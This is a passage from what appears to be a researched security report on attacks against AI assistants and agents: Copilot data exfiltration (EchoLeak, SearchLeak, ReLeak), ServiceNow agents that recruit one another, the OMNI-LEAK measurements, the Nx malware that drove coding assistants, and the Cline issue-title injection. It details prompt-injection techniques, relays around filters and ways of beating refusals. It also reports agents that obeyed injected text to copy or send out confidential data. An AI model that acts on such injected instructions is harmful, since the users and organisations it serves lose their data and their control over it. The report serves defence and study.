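| Answer from internal sources unless the user asks for outside ones | Scope violation, link-filter bypass | No |
| Permit only safe formatting in answers | Classifier bypass, scope violation, link-filter bypass | No |
| Permit or block web addresses by list | Link-filter bypass, relay | Yes |
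| Set a strict content security policy | Automatic image loading, relay | Yes |
| Load images only through a proxy that requires signed addresses | Automatic image loading, relay | Yes |
| Ask a person to approve the use of outside content | Classifier bypass, scope violation, link-filter bypass, automatic image loading | Yes |
| Scan outgoing traffic for sensitive data | None | No |

Except for human approval, every defense marked "yes" restricts where the browser can send requests. These defenses work even if the attacker controls everything the model writes, but labeling outside text works only if the model acts on the label, which doesn't always happen.

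Some of the marks are questionable. The table gives a "no" to answering from internal sources by default, yet the paper says that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses strangers' emails for questions about internal projects. The paper's statement seems right, because an email that never enters the prompt can't make the model write anything. The "no" makes sense only when the employee asks for outside mail, as people do whenever they ask for a summary of their inbox.

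The ratings for lists of permitted addresses look too generous. Copilot already had such a list for images, and Aim sent data out through a service on it. A list stops the leak only if no service on it will forward a request to an address the attacker chooses, and a company as large as Microsoft has many services to check.

Microsoft has not explained its fix in detail. Reddy and Gujral mention two reported changes: Copilot now removes the less common link notation and embedded images from incoming outside content, and organizations can restrict its use of external messages in some situations.

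### SearchLeak, a year later

On June 15, 2026, the security company Varonis, which later found the CoSnitch flaw, disclosed another way to get data out of Copilot. Its account, *SearchLeak* (2026), describes an attack that needed one click but no email in the victim's mailbox.

The attacker sent the employee a link to Copilot's enterprise search page by email, chat app or any other channel. The link led to a genuine Microsoft site, so security tools that check a link's reputation had no reason to block it. Its address contained a search query, which Copilot treated as instructions. When the employee clicked, Copilot searched their mail, took the title of a message and put it into the address of an image. Email titles sometimes contain login codes valid for several minutes, so even one title could help an attacker get into another account. The same method could reach calendar entries, SharePoint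 documents and other files open to the employee.

Microsoft had a safeguard that converted the formatting in Copilot's answers to harmless plain text. But it ran only after Copilot had finished writing, and the browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so the browser had already requested the image. Copilot's content security policy would have blocked a request to the attacker's server, so Varonis sent it through Microsoft's Bing search engine. Bing's search-by-image feature fetches a picture from whatever address it receives, so it sent a request to the attacker's address, which contained the stolen title.

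Microsoft published its record of SearchLeak, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), on June 4, after fixing the flaw. The record lists no exploitation. Microsoft labels the flaw critical but scores it only 6.5, which The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* attributes to the required click. The click explains only one point of the gap with EchoLeak, which Microsoft scored 9.3. The National Vulnerability Database gave EchoLeak 7.5, using the same settings Microsoft used for SearchLeak except for the click. The other 1.8 points come from Microsoft rating EchoLeak more severely on how far the damage could spread and on tampering with data.

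### Repairing one link at a time

Varonis points out that SearchLeak needed all three weaknesses. If Copilot hadn't followed the instructions in the query, the attacker couldn't have written anything into the answer. Without the delay, the safeguard would have turned the image into plain text, and without Bing, the browser would have blocked the request. A vendor can therefore stop a known attack by fixing whichever weakness is easiest to fix. This is a sensible way to protect customers quickly, but the attacker can then look for a replacement for that weakness and reuse the others.

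SearchLeak used such a replacement to send data out. Like EchoLeak, it relied on an image that loaded automatically and a Microsoft service that forwarded the request. Ravia had published Copilot's list of permitted image sources in June 2025. The list included Bing and Teams, and Bing could still be used to send data out a year later. Varonis now advises treating any permitted domain that fetches user-supplied addresses as a possible way to leak data, advice that also applied to EchoLeak.

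SearchLeak's instructions arrived differently, as the employee's own query. That would have defeated some of the defenses that Reddy and Gujral propose, because a system that labels strangers' emails or answers only from internal sources would have had nothing to label or exclude. Varonis had already used the same kind of link in Reprompt, an attack on the consumer version, Copilot Personal. The Next Web says Varonis reported Reprompt in August 2025 and Microsoft patched it in January 2026. Varonis was surprised that the method still worked on the enterprise product, which is supposed to have stronger protections.

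According to the published accounts, Varonis found a different entry point and a different relay that Microsoft's repair of EchoLeak had not covered, but did not break the repair itself. The accounts do not support The Next Web's broader claim that each attack bypassed protections the previous fix was supposed to establish.

On December 3, 2026, the team that found EchoLeak, now part of Cato Networks, disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Copilot, together called ReLeak. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a follow-up to EchoLeak. They began the same way, with an unread email that Copilot retrieved during an ordinary request. *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) lists an image address, a link to a saved file, and code as the three ways data left Copilot. Microsoft fixed the flaws on September 17, November 11 and November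 15, and Cato knows of no real attackers who have used them. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

Cato sells AI security products, but the details support its verdict. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) reports that the image route again ran through Bing, months after Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak. The code route got around a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, networks and programs a process can reach. Microsoft's documentation said this sandbox blocked outgoing traffic, but in this case it did not. If Copilot had stopped loading images in its answers, EchoLeak would have needed a click and SearchLeak would have had no way to send data out, but ReLeak could still have used its other two routes.

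## ServiceNow agents that enlisted agents with more access

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a single assistant, but some products divide work among several agents that can call on one another. Text that reaches one of these agents can lead another to use its tools. ServiceNow, whose software runs help desks and other internal services, sells such agents as Now Assist (since renamed Otto). In November 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni described how a help desk ticket from a user with few rights made Now Assist agents copy a record that the user could not open.

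### How the agents find one another

Now Assist agents can cooperate even if no developer has linked them in a workflow. AppOmni lists three conditions for this, all of which ServiceNow's default settings met:

- The language model has to support agent discovery. Both models that customers could choose at the time supported it.
- The agents have to belong to the same team. ServiceNow automatically groups agents that a company deploys to the same place, such as its standard chat assistant.
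- The agent that receives the work has to be "discoverable". ServiceNow marks agents this way when a company publishes them.

Two components then work in the background. The ReAct engine passes information between agents and assigns tasks. When it needs an agent for a task, the Orchestrator looks for the most suitable discoverable agent on the team. According to ServiceNow's *Understand the Now Assist AI agents*, an agent that runs into difficulties asks the Orchestrator for help. A company therefore doesn't have to give every agent every tool. But none of the three conditions concerns who wrote the text that led to the request.

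AppOmni says most users, and even administrators, don't realize these components exist. The name of the "discoverable" setting may add to the confusion. ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Virtual Agent Designer*, a help page from May 2025, says the setting lets the assistant call an agent that matches what a user has typed. An administrator could reasonably conclude that it controls how users reach agents and doesn't affect which agents can call each other.

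### From one ticket to another

Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents so that only an administrator could use them. One read and summarized incident tickets to categorize them. The other managed records, and could read, create and update tickets and other kinds of task.

Costello then created an account that could file tickets but not read anyone else's, and used it to file a new ticket. In the description field, Costello instructed the agent to copy another ticket's description into the new ticket before finishing its work, using other agents if necessary. When the administrator had the first agent process the ticket, the agents carried out the instructions. The owner of the low-privilege account could then open the ticket and read the confidential text. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

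The table shows whose permissions applied at each step.

| Step | Who or what acts | Whose permissions apply |
|---|---|---|
| File the ticket | Attacker | Attacker's |
| Ask for the ticket to be categorized | Administrator | Administrator's |
| Read the ticket | Categorizing agent | Administrator's |
| Copy the confidential text into the ticket | Record management agent | Administrator's |
| Open the altered ticket | Attacker | Attacker's, as the ticket's owner |

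Every step complied with the platform's access rules. By default, a Now Assist agent runs with the permissions of whoever started it, so both agents had the administrator's permissions. The second agent could do more only because it had a tool for changing records. The attacker needed both the administrator's permissions and that tool, and the injected text let the attacker use them together. If the attacker had started the same agents, the access rules would have stopped the agents from opening the confidential ticket.

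Companies can also give an agent its own account with fixed permissions, though ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents* recommends this only for specific needs. Such an agent can do things that the person using it cannot, so an attacker who was allowed to use it would not need to wait for an administrator.

In other tests, AppOmni used more complex text to make an agent give a malicious user the administrator role. When the platform could send email, agents also emailed the contents of records outside the organization. An attacker using email only has to get text into a record that an agent will read, whereas the ticket attack also requires an account that can open the altered ticket.

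AppOmni calls this second-order prompt injection. An attacker stores instructions in a record, and an agent working for someone else reads them and uses other agents to carry them out. The name resembles "second-order SQL injection", an older term for input that a program stores harmlessly and later runs as part of a database command. The attack begins as ordinary indirect prompt injection, which EchoLeak also used. The new part is the use of other agents, which makes one confused deputy instruct another.

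It also means that a company can't judge an agent's risk from that agent's tools alone. The company has to count the tools of every other agent it can reach, even if the agent looks harmless, like a ticket reader that only writes summaries. Willison's lethal trifecta can also be spread across several agents. One may read untrusted text, another may have access to private data and a third may be able to send email, so the team has all three parts of the trifecta even though no single agent does.

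### A flaw or a setting

When Costello reported the behavior, ServiceNow's security team confirmed that it was intended and updated the documentation to explain the risks more clearly. Costello agreed that it was not a bug, telling The Hacker News that it was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". ServiceNow left customers to choose suitable settings, but Costello considered the defaults themselves a risk because they are easy to overlook.

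The classification affects what customers have to do. ServiceNow gave a separate flaw in its agent software a number in the public catalog, and MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) lists the affected versions, so an administrator can check whether to update. Customers can't install an update to remove intended behavior, so they have to learn about the risk and change their settings.

Costello's criticism of the defaults seems fair, because a company that publishes two agents to the same chat assistant has not necessarily decided that one may use the other. But the discovery defaults are only part of the cause, since AppOmni also says that these attacks succeed only when tools run without human approval, which it treats as a choice made during tool setup. Costello's warning that organizations not closely checking their settings are "likely already at risk" therefore goes beyond the evidence, which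 comes from one arrangement of agents and doesn't show how many customers have a similar one.

AppOmni (2025) also had a commercial interest, since it announced a product to protect Now Assist agents on November 19, 2025. The AI Agent Index, a catalog hosted by MIT, lists the finding as risk research, not an incident.

### What each setting prevents

The most direct protection is supervised execution, in which a person must approve a tool's action before it runs. AppOmni recommends it for every tool that can change records or send email. In the ticket attack, the administrator had asked only for a category, so a request to approve an edit to a ticket would probably have looked odd, if it showed the edit clearly and the administrator read it. Approval is harder to arrange for agents that start automatically, because there is no user in the conversation to give it.

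The autonomous override setting can cancel this protection. When it is on, an agent with even one unsupervised tool runs all its tools without supervision. ServiceNow leaves the override off by default, so The Hacker News's recommendation to disable it applies only to customers who have turned it on. For other customers, it means checking that the override is still off.

Putting agents on separate teams prevents them from finding other agents they have no reason to use. If the ticket reader and the record manager had been on different teams, the reader could not have passed the request to the record manager. The reader would still have read the attacker's text and might have followed its instructions using its own tools. Separation also doesn't help if an administrator asks the record manager to read the ticket, because that agent can both read the instructions and carry them out.

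AppOmni also advises companies to monitor their agents by comparing the original task with the tools the agents use. This could catch when a categorizing task leads to an edit of an unrelated record, though perhaps only after the edit.

ServiceNow has since added a control that Costello's advice did not include. In December 2025, it released role masking, which limits the permissions an agent takes from its user. ServiceNow groups permissions into roles, and the agent gets only those that the user holds and the agent's builder has approved:

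agent's roles = user's roles ∩ approved roles

Chen, a ServiceNow employee, says builders now have to configure this setting, but does not present it as a response to AppOmni. Masking could have stopped an agent from making someone an administrator, since an agent that categorizes tickets doesn't need that power. It might not have stopped the ticket attack, because an agent that handles everyone's tickets may need a role that can read and edit them all.

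New ServiceNow installations also refuse access to agents unless an administrator has specified who may use them. Older installations have to opt in to this restriction. It would not have helped in Costello's test, because the person who started the agents was allowed to use them. ServiceNow points out that such rules control who can start an agent, not what the agent can do afterward.

In May 2026, ServiceNow demonstrated a kill switch on stage. Fortune (2026) reports that one button revoked a hijacked agent's permissions and traced what it had done. In the demonstration, a simulated alert had already identified the prompt injection. A real company would have to notice the attack before using the switch, and a hijacked agent can copy a ticket in the meantime.

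### OMNI-LEAK

AppOmni showed that the attack can work, but not how often it succeeds. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) measured a similar attack on a system they built. A coordinating agent received the user's request and assigned parts of it to two other agents. The database agent turned questions into SQL queries and reported the answers, and the notification agent wrote and sent emails. Only the coordinating agent had information about both.

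The database held a public table of employees and a private table with their Social Security numbers. If the user didn't have permission to see the private table, the database agent could not read it or even learn that it existed. The attacker lacked this permission, so they had to wait for someone who had it.

The attack began with text in the department field of the public table. When a user with full access asked an ordinary question about departments, the database agent read the text, fetched the Social Security numbers and put them in its answer with a request to email them. The coordinating agent passed the request to the notification agent, which sent the numbers to the attacker.

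The researchers wrote ten attacks in two versions, one for an attacker who knew how the private table was laid out and one for an attacker who did not. They combined these with five ordinary questions and three database sizes, and ran each combination ten times, for 3,000 runs per model. An attack counted as successful only if the right data reached the right address. Their main measure is the expected number of questions per successful attack, E:

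E = ⌈N / S⌉

N is the number of runs, S is the number of successes, and the brackets mean rounding up. The attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) is therefore roughly 1/E. The table gives the range of E across the three database sizes.

| Model | Attacker knows the table's layout | Attacker doesn't know it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4–6 (about 17–25%) | 7–9 (about 11–14%) |
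| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 (about 6–11%) | 14–20 (about 5–7%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 (about 4–6%) | 34–56 (about 2–3%) |
| o4-mini | 500 on the smallest database (0.2%), no success on the others | No success |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No success | No success |

The paper's tables are inconsistent in places. For example, one lists 17 questions for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the smallest database, and another lists 33.

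Database size made no consistent difference. Hiding the table's layout cut the attack's success rate against GPT-4.1 by roughly half to two-thirds, although Naik and colleagues conclude that it adds little protection. Three of the five models still leaked data to an attacker who did not know the layout.

Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score applies only to attacks that used email. The researchers also tested a system without the notification agent, where the injected text was a request to copy the numbers into the public table. Claude Sonnet 4 leaked them about once in every 9 to 12 questions when the attacker knew the layout, and once in 78 to 500 when the attacker didn't. It had often identified the email version as an attack, but in one logged case it took very similar text for an ordinary message blocking its work. The researchers suspect that its safety training covered suspicious email addresses.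 This matters to ServiceNow customers because Costello's ticket attack also copied data to a place the attacker could read, without using email.

The attacks' success also depended on which model filled each role. With GPT-4.1 mini as the coordinator and Claude Sonnet 4 in the other roles, attacks succeeded in only two of six test conditions, and rarely in those. With the models swapped, they succeeded in all six, about once in every 6 to 16 questions. GPT-4.1 mini had paraphrased the attacker's instructions when it reported to the coordinator, so Claude Sonnet 4 never received the suspicious wording. The agent that reads outside text may therefore need a company's most resistant model at least as much as the coordinator does.

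The injected text also disrupted ordinary work, which might reveal an attack. GPT-4.1 answered 92–100% of the users' questions correctly without an attack and about 62–78% with one.

The experiment tested five models from 2025, and the leading companies have since released stronger ones. The researchers placed the text in the database themselves, used a fixed set of attacks and tested no defenses, although they recommend monitoring every exchange between agents. The attack success rates they measured could understate the risk from an attacker who adapts the wording to the target, or overstate it for a company that filters its data.

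Naik and colleagues warn that even a success rate of 1 in 500 could leak data within five days at a company of 100 people. This assumes that everyone has access to the Social Security numbers and asks one question a day that retrieves the attacker's text. In most companies few people have that access, so the leak would probably take much longer. Even a low success rate is still a risk, because the text stays in the database and each suitable question is another chance for the attack to work.

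### How far one injected text travels

In the ServiceNow test, one agent received the text and passed its request to another, but the stolen data stayed on the platform, in a ticket the attacker could open. In OMNI-LEAK, the request passed through three agents and the data left the organization. Data also left the organization in AppOmni's email tests.

ServiceNow's Orchestrator finds agents that can help, so the attacker didn't have to know which agents the company had. In OMNI-LEAK, by contrast, the database agent had no information about other agents and could only return an answer, so the attacker's request had to be included in that answer and get the coordinating agent to act on it. Withholding information about other agents did not contain the attack, because the agents shared a coordinator that accepted requests from any of them.

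Neither attack required the kind of reconnaissance that Zenity used to learn the names of an agent's tools, although Costello's text did name the ticket to copy. Unlike the injected email in the tests by Greshake and colleagues, neither attack spread by itself. Each text affected only the agents working on one user's request.

OMNI-LEAK also shows that separating agents into teams does little to prevent leaks when a single agent has enough tools. Naik and colleagues tested the database agent without a coordinator or other agents. When the attacker knew the table's layout, GPT-4.1 mini copied the private numbers into the public table about once in every six or seven questions. The agent could leak the data without help because it could read the attacker's text, read the private data and write to a place the attacker could see.

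### An attacker's agent against a company's agent

A person wrote the text that misled the agents in all these tests, but an attacker's own agent could write it instead. Axios' *Your agents can be hacked by other agents* reported in September 2026 that Dave Gerry, chief executive of the security company Bugcrowd, expected attacks on companies' agents to become the most common way to break into their systems. It also noted that in many of the recent cases at AI labs, agents acted in unintended ways but did not hack each other to break into an organization.

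At least one attempt has been documented. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) describes a GitHub account of that name that attacked at least seven public code projects in February and March 2026. The account called itself an autonomous agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. Sharma, who works for StepSecurity, a company that sells protection against such attacks, accepts that description, though it comes from the attacker.

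One of the projects used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to review changes that outsiders proposed. The bot proposed a change that replaced the project's instruction file for Claude, and Claude Code loaded the new file as trusted instructions. The file contained instructions to alter another file, save the change to the project and post a false approval. Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, recognized the injection, refused and warned the project's maintainers. The bot tried again with text disguised as review guidelines, and Claude Code refused that too.

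Sharma also credits the project's limits on the reviewer's tools. The model could read proposed changes and post comments but not edit files. It therefore could not have carried out the first two instructions even if it had tried. It could still have posted a false approval as a comment, so the project depended on the model to refuse that instruction.

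## Malware that ordered coding assistants to search developers' machines

In August 2025, an attacker put malware into Nx, a free JavaScript build and testing tool with about 4.6 million downloads a week. The malware stole passwords and keys from developers' computers. It also started the AI coding assistants it found there and instructed them to find sensitive files. This was a real attack with more than a thousand victims, while researchers staged most of the earlier attacks in this report. Security companies call it "s1ngularity", after the name the malware gave to the places where it published the stolen data.

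### How the malware reached developers

Nx distributes its software through npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. Anyone who holds the project's publishing token can upload a new version. Nx kept that token in its build pipeline, the automated jobs that test, package and publish software.

On August 21, Nx added a job that checked the titles of proposed changes. According to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, Nx's own account, the job inserted each title into a command without cleaning it first, so an outsider could put a command in a title and the pipeline would run it. The job had no access to the publishing token, but it had permission to alter the project and start other jobs. The attacker used the title-checking job to start the publishing job with a changed script, which sent the token out.

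Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* reports that a security researcher publicly pointed out the flaw on the day Nx introduced it, and that Nx tried to undo the change a day later. The attacker still stole the token on August 24, probably through an old branch of the project that still contained the faulty job (Kurmi, 2025, *s1ngularity*). No AI agent took part in this theft, unlike the later theft of release credentials from the coding tool Cline.

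The first malicious version appeared on npm at 10:32 p.m. UTC on August 26, and seven more versions of the main package followed in about two hours. npm removed them roughly four hours after the first, though Kurmi reports that npm found more infected Nx packages later that morning. The malicious versions lacked the signature that shows a package came from the project's own pipeline. Its absence helped Nx understand what had happened, but npm doesn't stop people from installing packages without it.

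The malware ran as soon as npm installed the package. Some victims never chose to install it. They only opened a code editor with the Nx Console extension, which downloaded and ran the newest version of Nx to check its version number.

Nx has since stopped using a stored publishing token. npm now accepts Nx releases only from the project's own pipeline, and a person must approve each one with a second login factor.

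### What the assistants did for the malware

Ordinary code did most of the stealing. It copied the computer's environment variables, which often contain keys, along with the developer's GitHub token and npm settings. It then checked for three command-line assistants: Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Amazon Q. It started each one it found with an option that turns off requests for the user's approval, and gave it a written task.

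In *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*, Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025) report that the assistants only had to list files that might be worth stealing. The malware then read those files and uploaded them, along with the other data it had collected, to a new public repository (a project folder on GitHub) in the victim's own account. This required the victim's GitHub token, so the stolen data may never have left computers without one. The malware also changed a settings file so that each new terminal window tried to shut the computer down. The malware did nothing on Windows.

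This attack differs from prompt injection through content. In the notation from the first section, the Nx malware wrote the task T, whereas EchoLeak's email changed an observation O_t. The assistant had no genuine user request to compare the malware's instructions with, and no outside document to distrust. A filter on incoming emails and web pages would have found nothing. Training a model to prioritize its user over other sources would have helped the attacker, because the malware's instructions arrived as the user's.

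The assistants were not quite confused deputies either. Hardy's compiler could write to a file that the customer could not, but the assistants and the Nx malware both ran under the developer's account, so the assistants had no obvious access to files that the malware could not already reach. Kurmi writes that the malware used the assistants to get past traditional security boundaries, but file permissions were not one of them. The assistants were useful because they could judge which files fitted a loose description in plain English.

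Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) treats this as an extension of "living off the land", in which intruders use programs already on a machine instead of bringing their own. Developers routinely ask their assistants to search folders, so a search ordered by malware may not look unusual. Google Cloud advises companies to monitor assistants as closely as they monitor administrators' command-line tools.

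### Where the searches failed

The malware published the data it stole, so outsiders could check how well the assistants had worked. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by the cloud security company Wiz, draws on data from over 1,000 of the more than 1,700 users whose secrets leaked. The table shows the search from start to finish.

| What the search needed | What Wiz found |
|---|---|
| An installed assistant | About half of victims had one, most often Claude |
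| A working setup | Some assistants had no credit, faulty credentials or other configuration problems |
| A model willing to do the task | Claude refused in almost a quarter of interactions, Amazon Q behaved similarly, and Gemini refused less often |
| Permission to search widely | Default directory limits stopped almost a quarter of Gemini interactions |
| A search in the right place | Many searches covered only Nx's own folder and produced 14 or 15 harmless files |
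| Stolen data at the end | The assistants' searches yielded data in under a quarter of cases |

These shares have different bases, so multiplying them would not give the final figure. For example, the refusal rate is a share of interactions with Claude, while the first row is a share of victims.

It is also unclear whether "under a quarter of cases" includes computers with no assistant. Wiz found leaked files in 250 cases in its sample of over 1,000, which suggests that those computers are included. If so, the search produced files on perhaps as many as half of the computers that had an assistant. That is a higher rate than Wiz's summary suggests, but some of those files were the harmless ones from Nx's folder.

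GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked credentials, got lower numbers in its own count (2025). It found an assistant on 33% of compromised systems. The malware tried to use assistants on 366 systems, but the requested list of files appeared on only 95 of them (26%), or about 9% of all the systems counted.

Refusals explain only part of the shortfall. GitGuardian suggests that many assistants refused the task, which it calls an unintentional but valuable security control, and some did reply that they would not help harvest credentials. But directory limits stopped about the same share of Gemini's searches as refusals did of Claude's, without relying on the model to detect anything suspicious. Unpaid bills also protected some victims.

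### What the assistants added

Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct valid secrets in the roughly 20,000 files that the assistants' searches led to. Across the whole attack, GitGuardian counted 2,349 distinct leaked secrets, about half of which still worked when it checked. The assistants' searches therefore account for less than a tenth of the working secrets, although the two counts come from different samples and may not use the same test of a working secret.

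Most of the secrets found were keys for AI services and cloud platforms. An attacker can do a great deal of damage with a single cloud key, so losing even a few secrets can be serious. Wiz had seen no successful theft of cryptocurrency data, although the first version of the malware had prompted the assistants to look for wallets.

Ordinary code could probably have done that first search better. The instructions listed particular file names and folders, and a short program can match names without needing an account, running out of credit or refusing. Existing programs can also recognize secrets by their format. Attackers used one of these, TruffleHog, to harvest credentials in another attack on npm packages in late 2025. Google Cloud attributes that attack to a group it calls UNC6566.

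Wiz sees some reasons for attackers to use an assistant anyway. It is flexible, and security software may not recognize the technique. But the attack works less consistently, because more things have to go right. Gooding and colleagues at the security company Socket say their scanner flagged this malware shortly after it was published, despite the new technique.

The attacker seems to have noticed the problem. The malware went through three wordings of the task in about two hours. The first focused on wallets and keys. Another presented the search as an authorized security test and asked for a much wider range of text files, and a third dropped that claim and focused on configuration files. Wiz links the security test claim to refusals, so it appears to have backfired. The attacker could have learned this from the stolen data, because the malware uploaded the assistants' replies along with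 the files. It is unknown whether the attacker read the replies, and Wiz doesn't publish a refusal rate for each version.

The incident was among the first documented cases of malware commanding a victim's assistant. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which calls the malware QUIETVAULT, lists it as seen in real operations and not just in experiments. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* (2025) calls the incident a turning point in attackers' use of AI, but that overstates the harm that came from using the assistants. Most of the trouble that followed came from the GitHub tokens, which the attacker would have had even if the malware had left the assistants alone.

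### From stolen tokens to private code

GitHub hid the repositories of stolen data on the morning of August 27, but this did not cancel the tokens inside them. Wiz found that almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked a day later, and almost 80% on the evening of August 29. GitHub then revoked most of them, leaving about 5% working.

By then attackers had used them to rename private repositories and make the code public, starting on August 28. Wiz counted over 6,700 repositories from at least 480 accounts, two-thirds of which belonged to organizations. One organization had more than 700 exposed. GitGuardian counted 10,767, and neither company explains the difference. Developers often leave credentials in private code, and GitGuardian found 11,168 working secrets in the exposed repositories, about ten times as many as the malware had published directly. From August 31, attackers used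 two compromised accounts to publish over 500 repositories from a single organization.

Many companies did not know they were affected because the first leaks appeared in employees' own GitHub accounts, which company logs don't cover. When Wiz contacted more than 50 large organizations, the vast majority said this was the first they had heard of it.

### The cloud takeover by UNC6426

Attackers used a single stolen token to take control of one company's cloud systems in less than 72 hours. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, investigated the breach. Google Cloud, which does not name the company, attributes the takeover to UNC6426, Google's label for a group it has not identified.

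An employee opened a code editor with the Nx Console extension, which triggered an update and ran the malware. The malware took the employee's GitHub token and published it. Later that day, an unknown group used the token to enter the company's GitHub account. Two days after the infection, UNC6426 was searching the company's build pipeline for secrets. It found the credentials of a service account, an account for a program instead of a person.

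The company had set up Amazon's cloud platform, AWS, to trust its GitHub pipeline. This common arrangement has a security benefit, because the pipeline receives temporary credentials when it needs to deploy software instead of storing a password. UNC6426 used the service account to request those credentials, which carried far more permissions than deployment required. They included permission to create new roles, so UNC6426 created one with full administrator rights.

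It then copied files from the company's cloud storage, shut down production servers and databases, decrypted application keys and made all the company's internal repositories public. The company noticed three days after the infection and quickly removed the intruders.

In the detailed account in Google Cloud's report, ordinary code stole the token, and the later steps relied on a conventional hacking tool and excessive permissions. The malware also started an assistant on the employee's computer to try to list files, but Google Cloud doesn't report any result. These details don't support the claim in the report's opening summary that the attackers used language models to automate the theft of credentials and the move from a developer's machine to the cloud.

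UNC6426 may not have written the malware. Google Cloud attributes the Nx compromise to an "unknown threat group", and anyone watching GitHub that night could have copied a published token. But UNC6426 renamed the company's repositories in the same style as the attackers who exposed thousands of others that week, so it may have helped expose those too.

Google Cloud's main advice is to give the pipeline only the permissions it needs (least privilege). If the deployment role had lacked standing permission to create administrators, the attack would have slowed considerably or stopped at that point. Google Cloud also recommends tokens that expire quickly and grant access only to particular repositories.

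### Whether malware uses assistants better in 2026

Attackers tried the technique again in early 2026. On Open VSX, a public registry of editor extensions, they published two malicious versions of the extension for Trivy, a program that checks software for known flaws. The US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2026-28353* describes code designed to make a local coding agent both collect sensitive information and send it out. In the Nx attack, by contrast, ordinary code sent the data out.

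Robert writes in a blog post on the attack that the first version's instructions ran to about 2,000 words and covered every available way of sending data out. The second version used only one method, which was to have the assistant publish a report in a GitHub repository with a set name. OSV's *MAL-2026-2230* (2026), a record in a public database of malicious packages, also notes that the attacker refined the code between versions.

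The extension was available for about 34 hours, and Robert found no public repository with the name the attacker had chosen. This suggests that the second version achieved little. The missing repository is weaker evidence about the first version, which could have sent data by routes that leave no public trace. Nobody has published figures like Wiz's for this attack, so it offers no evidence that assistants have become more useful to malware, even though the models behind them have improved greatly since August 2025.

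Some attackers had access to a coding assistant but did not use it. On October 30, 2026, a malicious version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension appeared on Open VSX. OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) found that the attacker had left the assistant unchanged and added a short program that ran before it. That program gathered details about the computer and tried to give the attacker lasting remote access, neither of which needed a language model. Arghire's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that the extension reached users through Cursor's extension marketplace.

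Other malware steals the assistants' credentials. *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026) describes malware that takes keys and tokens from several popular assistants, including Claude and Gemini. Ordinary code can do this regardless of how the model responds.

The larger change in 2026 is that malware increasingly comes with its own choice of models. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM, which researchers reported in September. It queries DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini before choosing its next action, and can keep running if one of them is unavailable. *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (Markovic, 2026) covers both CLOSEDQUORUM and CAIRN, a free framework from the security group Cisco Talos for finding such malware. Tom's Hardware's *New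 AI-driven Windows malware feeds stolen data to Claude* describes a program that has Claude rank a victim's assets by value. If a model refuses, the program can switch to another or skip the ranking.

In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) concluded that attackers were moving from early trials of AI to using it on an industrial scale. In October, Poireault's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) reported on an attacker's agent designed to carry out a whole attack without human help.

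These designs avoid several of the failures Wiz recorded. The malware no longer needs a victim who has installed and paid for an assistant, and one refusal doesn't end the attempt. Directory limits on the victim's assistant don't restrict the malware. But it has to contact outside AI services, so defenders can look for that network traffic, and the companies that run those services can close the attacker's accounts.

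## An issue title that led to Cline's release credentials

In the Nx attack, a faulty job in the project's build pipeline ran part of a title written by an outsider as a command. Cline, an open-source AI coding tool, had a similar weakness from December 2025 to February 2026, when its pipeline passed issue titles to an AI agent that could run commands. On February 17, 2026, someone used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line program. The thief most likely got the credential through the agent, but nobody has published a complete record of the theft.

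### The agent that sorted issues

Cline's developers keep its code on GitHub, and GitHub Actions runs their build pipeline. They release an editor extension through the VS Code Marketplace and Open VSX, and a command-line program through npm. Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue, which is a public bug report or request.

On December 21, 2025, Cline added a job that started Anthropic's Claude whenever someone opened an issue. The agent was meant to save the maintainers time by analyzing the issue and writing a first response. *Clinejection* (Adnan Khan, 2026) explains that this setup was dangerous because Cline let any GitHub user trigger the agent, and the job copied the issue's title straight into the prompt. The agent could also run commands, edit files and fetch web pages.

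Khan, a security researcher, tested the weakness on a copy of the project. The issue title contained an instruction to install software before continuing its work, which Claude Opus 4.5 followed in every attempt, though Khan doesn't say how many there were. Installing software can run code that comes with it, so the model had no chance to inspect what it had started. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) compares the arrangement to giving every GitHub user a command line in the company's pipeline.

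Cline had limited the job's GitHub permissions so that it could read the project's code and write to issues, but not change the code. The job ran on a temporary machine, and the only credential it could reach directly was a key for Anthropic's service. Someone who checked only those permissions could reasonably have judged the agent low-risk.

### From the shared cache to the release job

Build jobs often need the same files, such as the packages a program depends on, so GitHub lets them keep copies in a cache instead of downloading them each time. At the time, any job that ran on the project's main branch could read and write the same cache, even if its own instructions didn't use one. The limits on the agent's job did not restrict this access.

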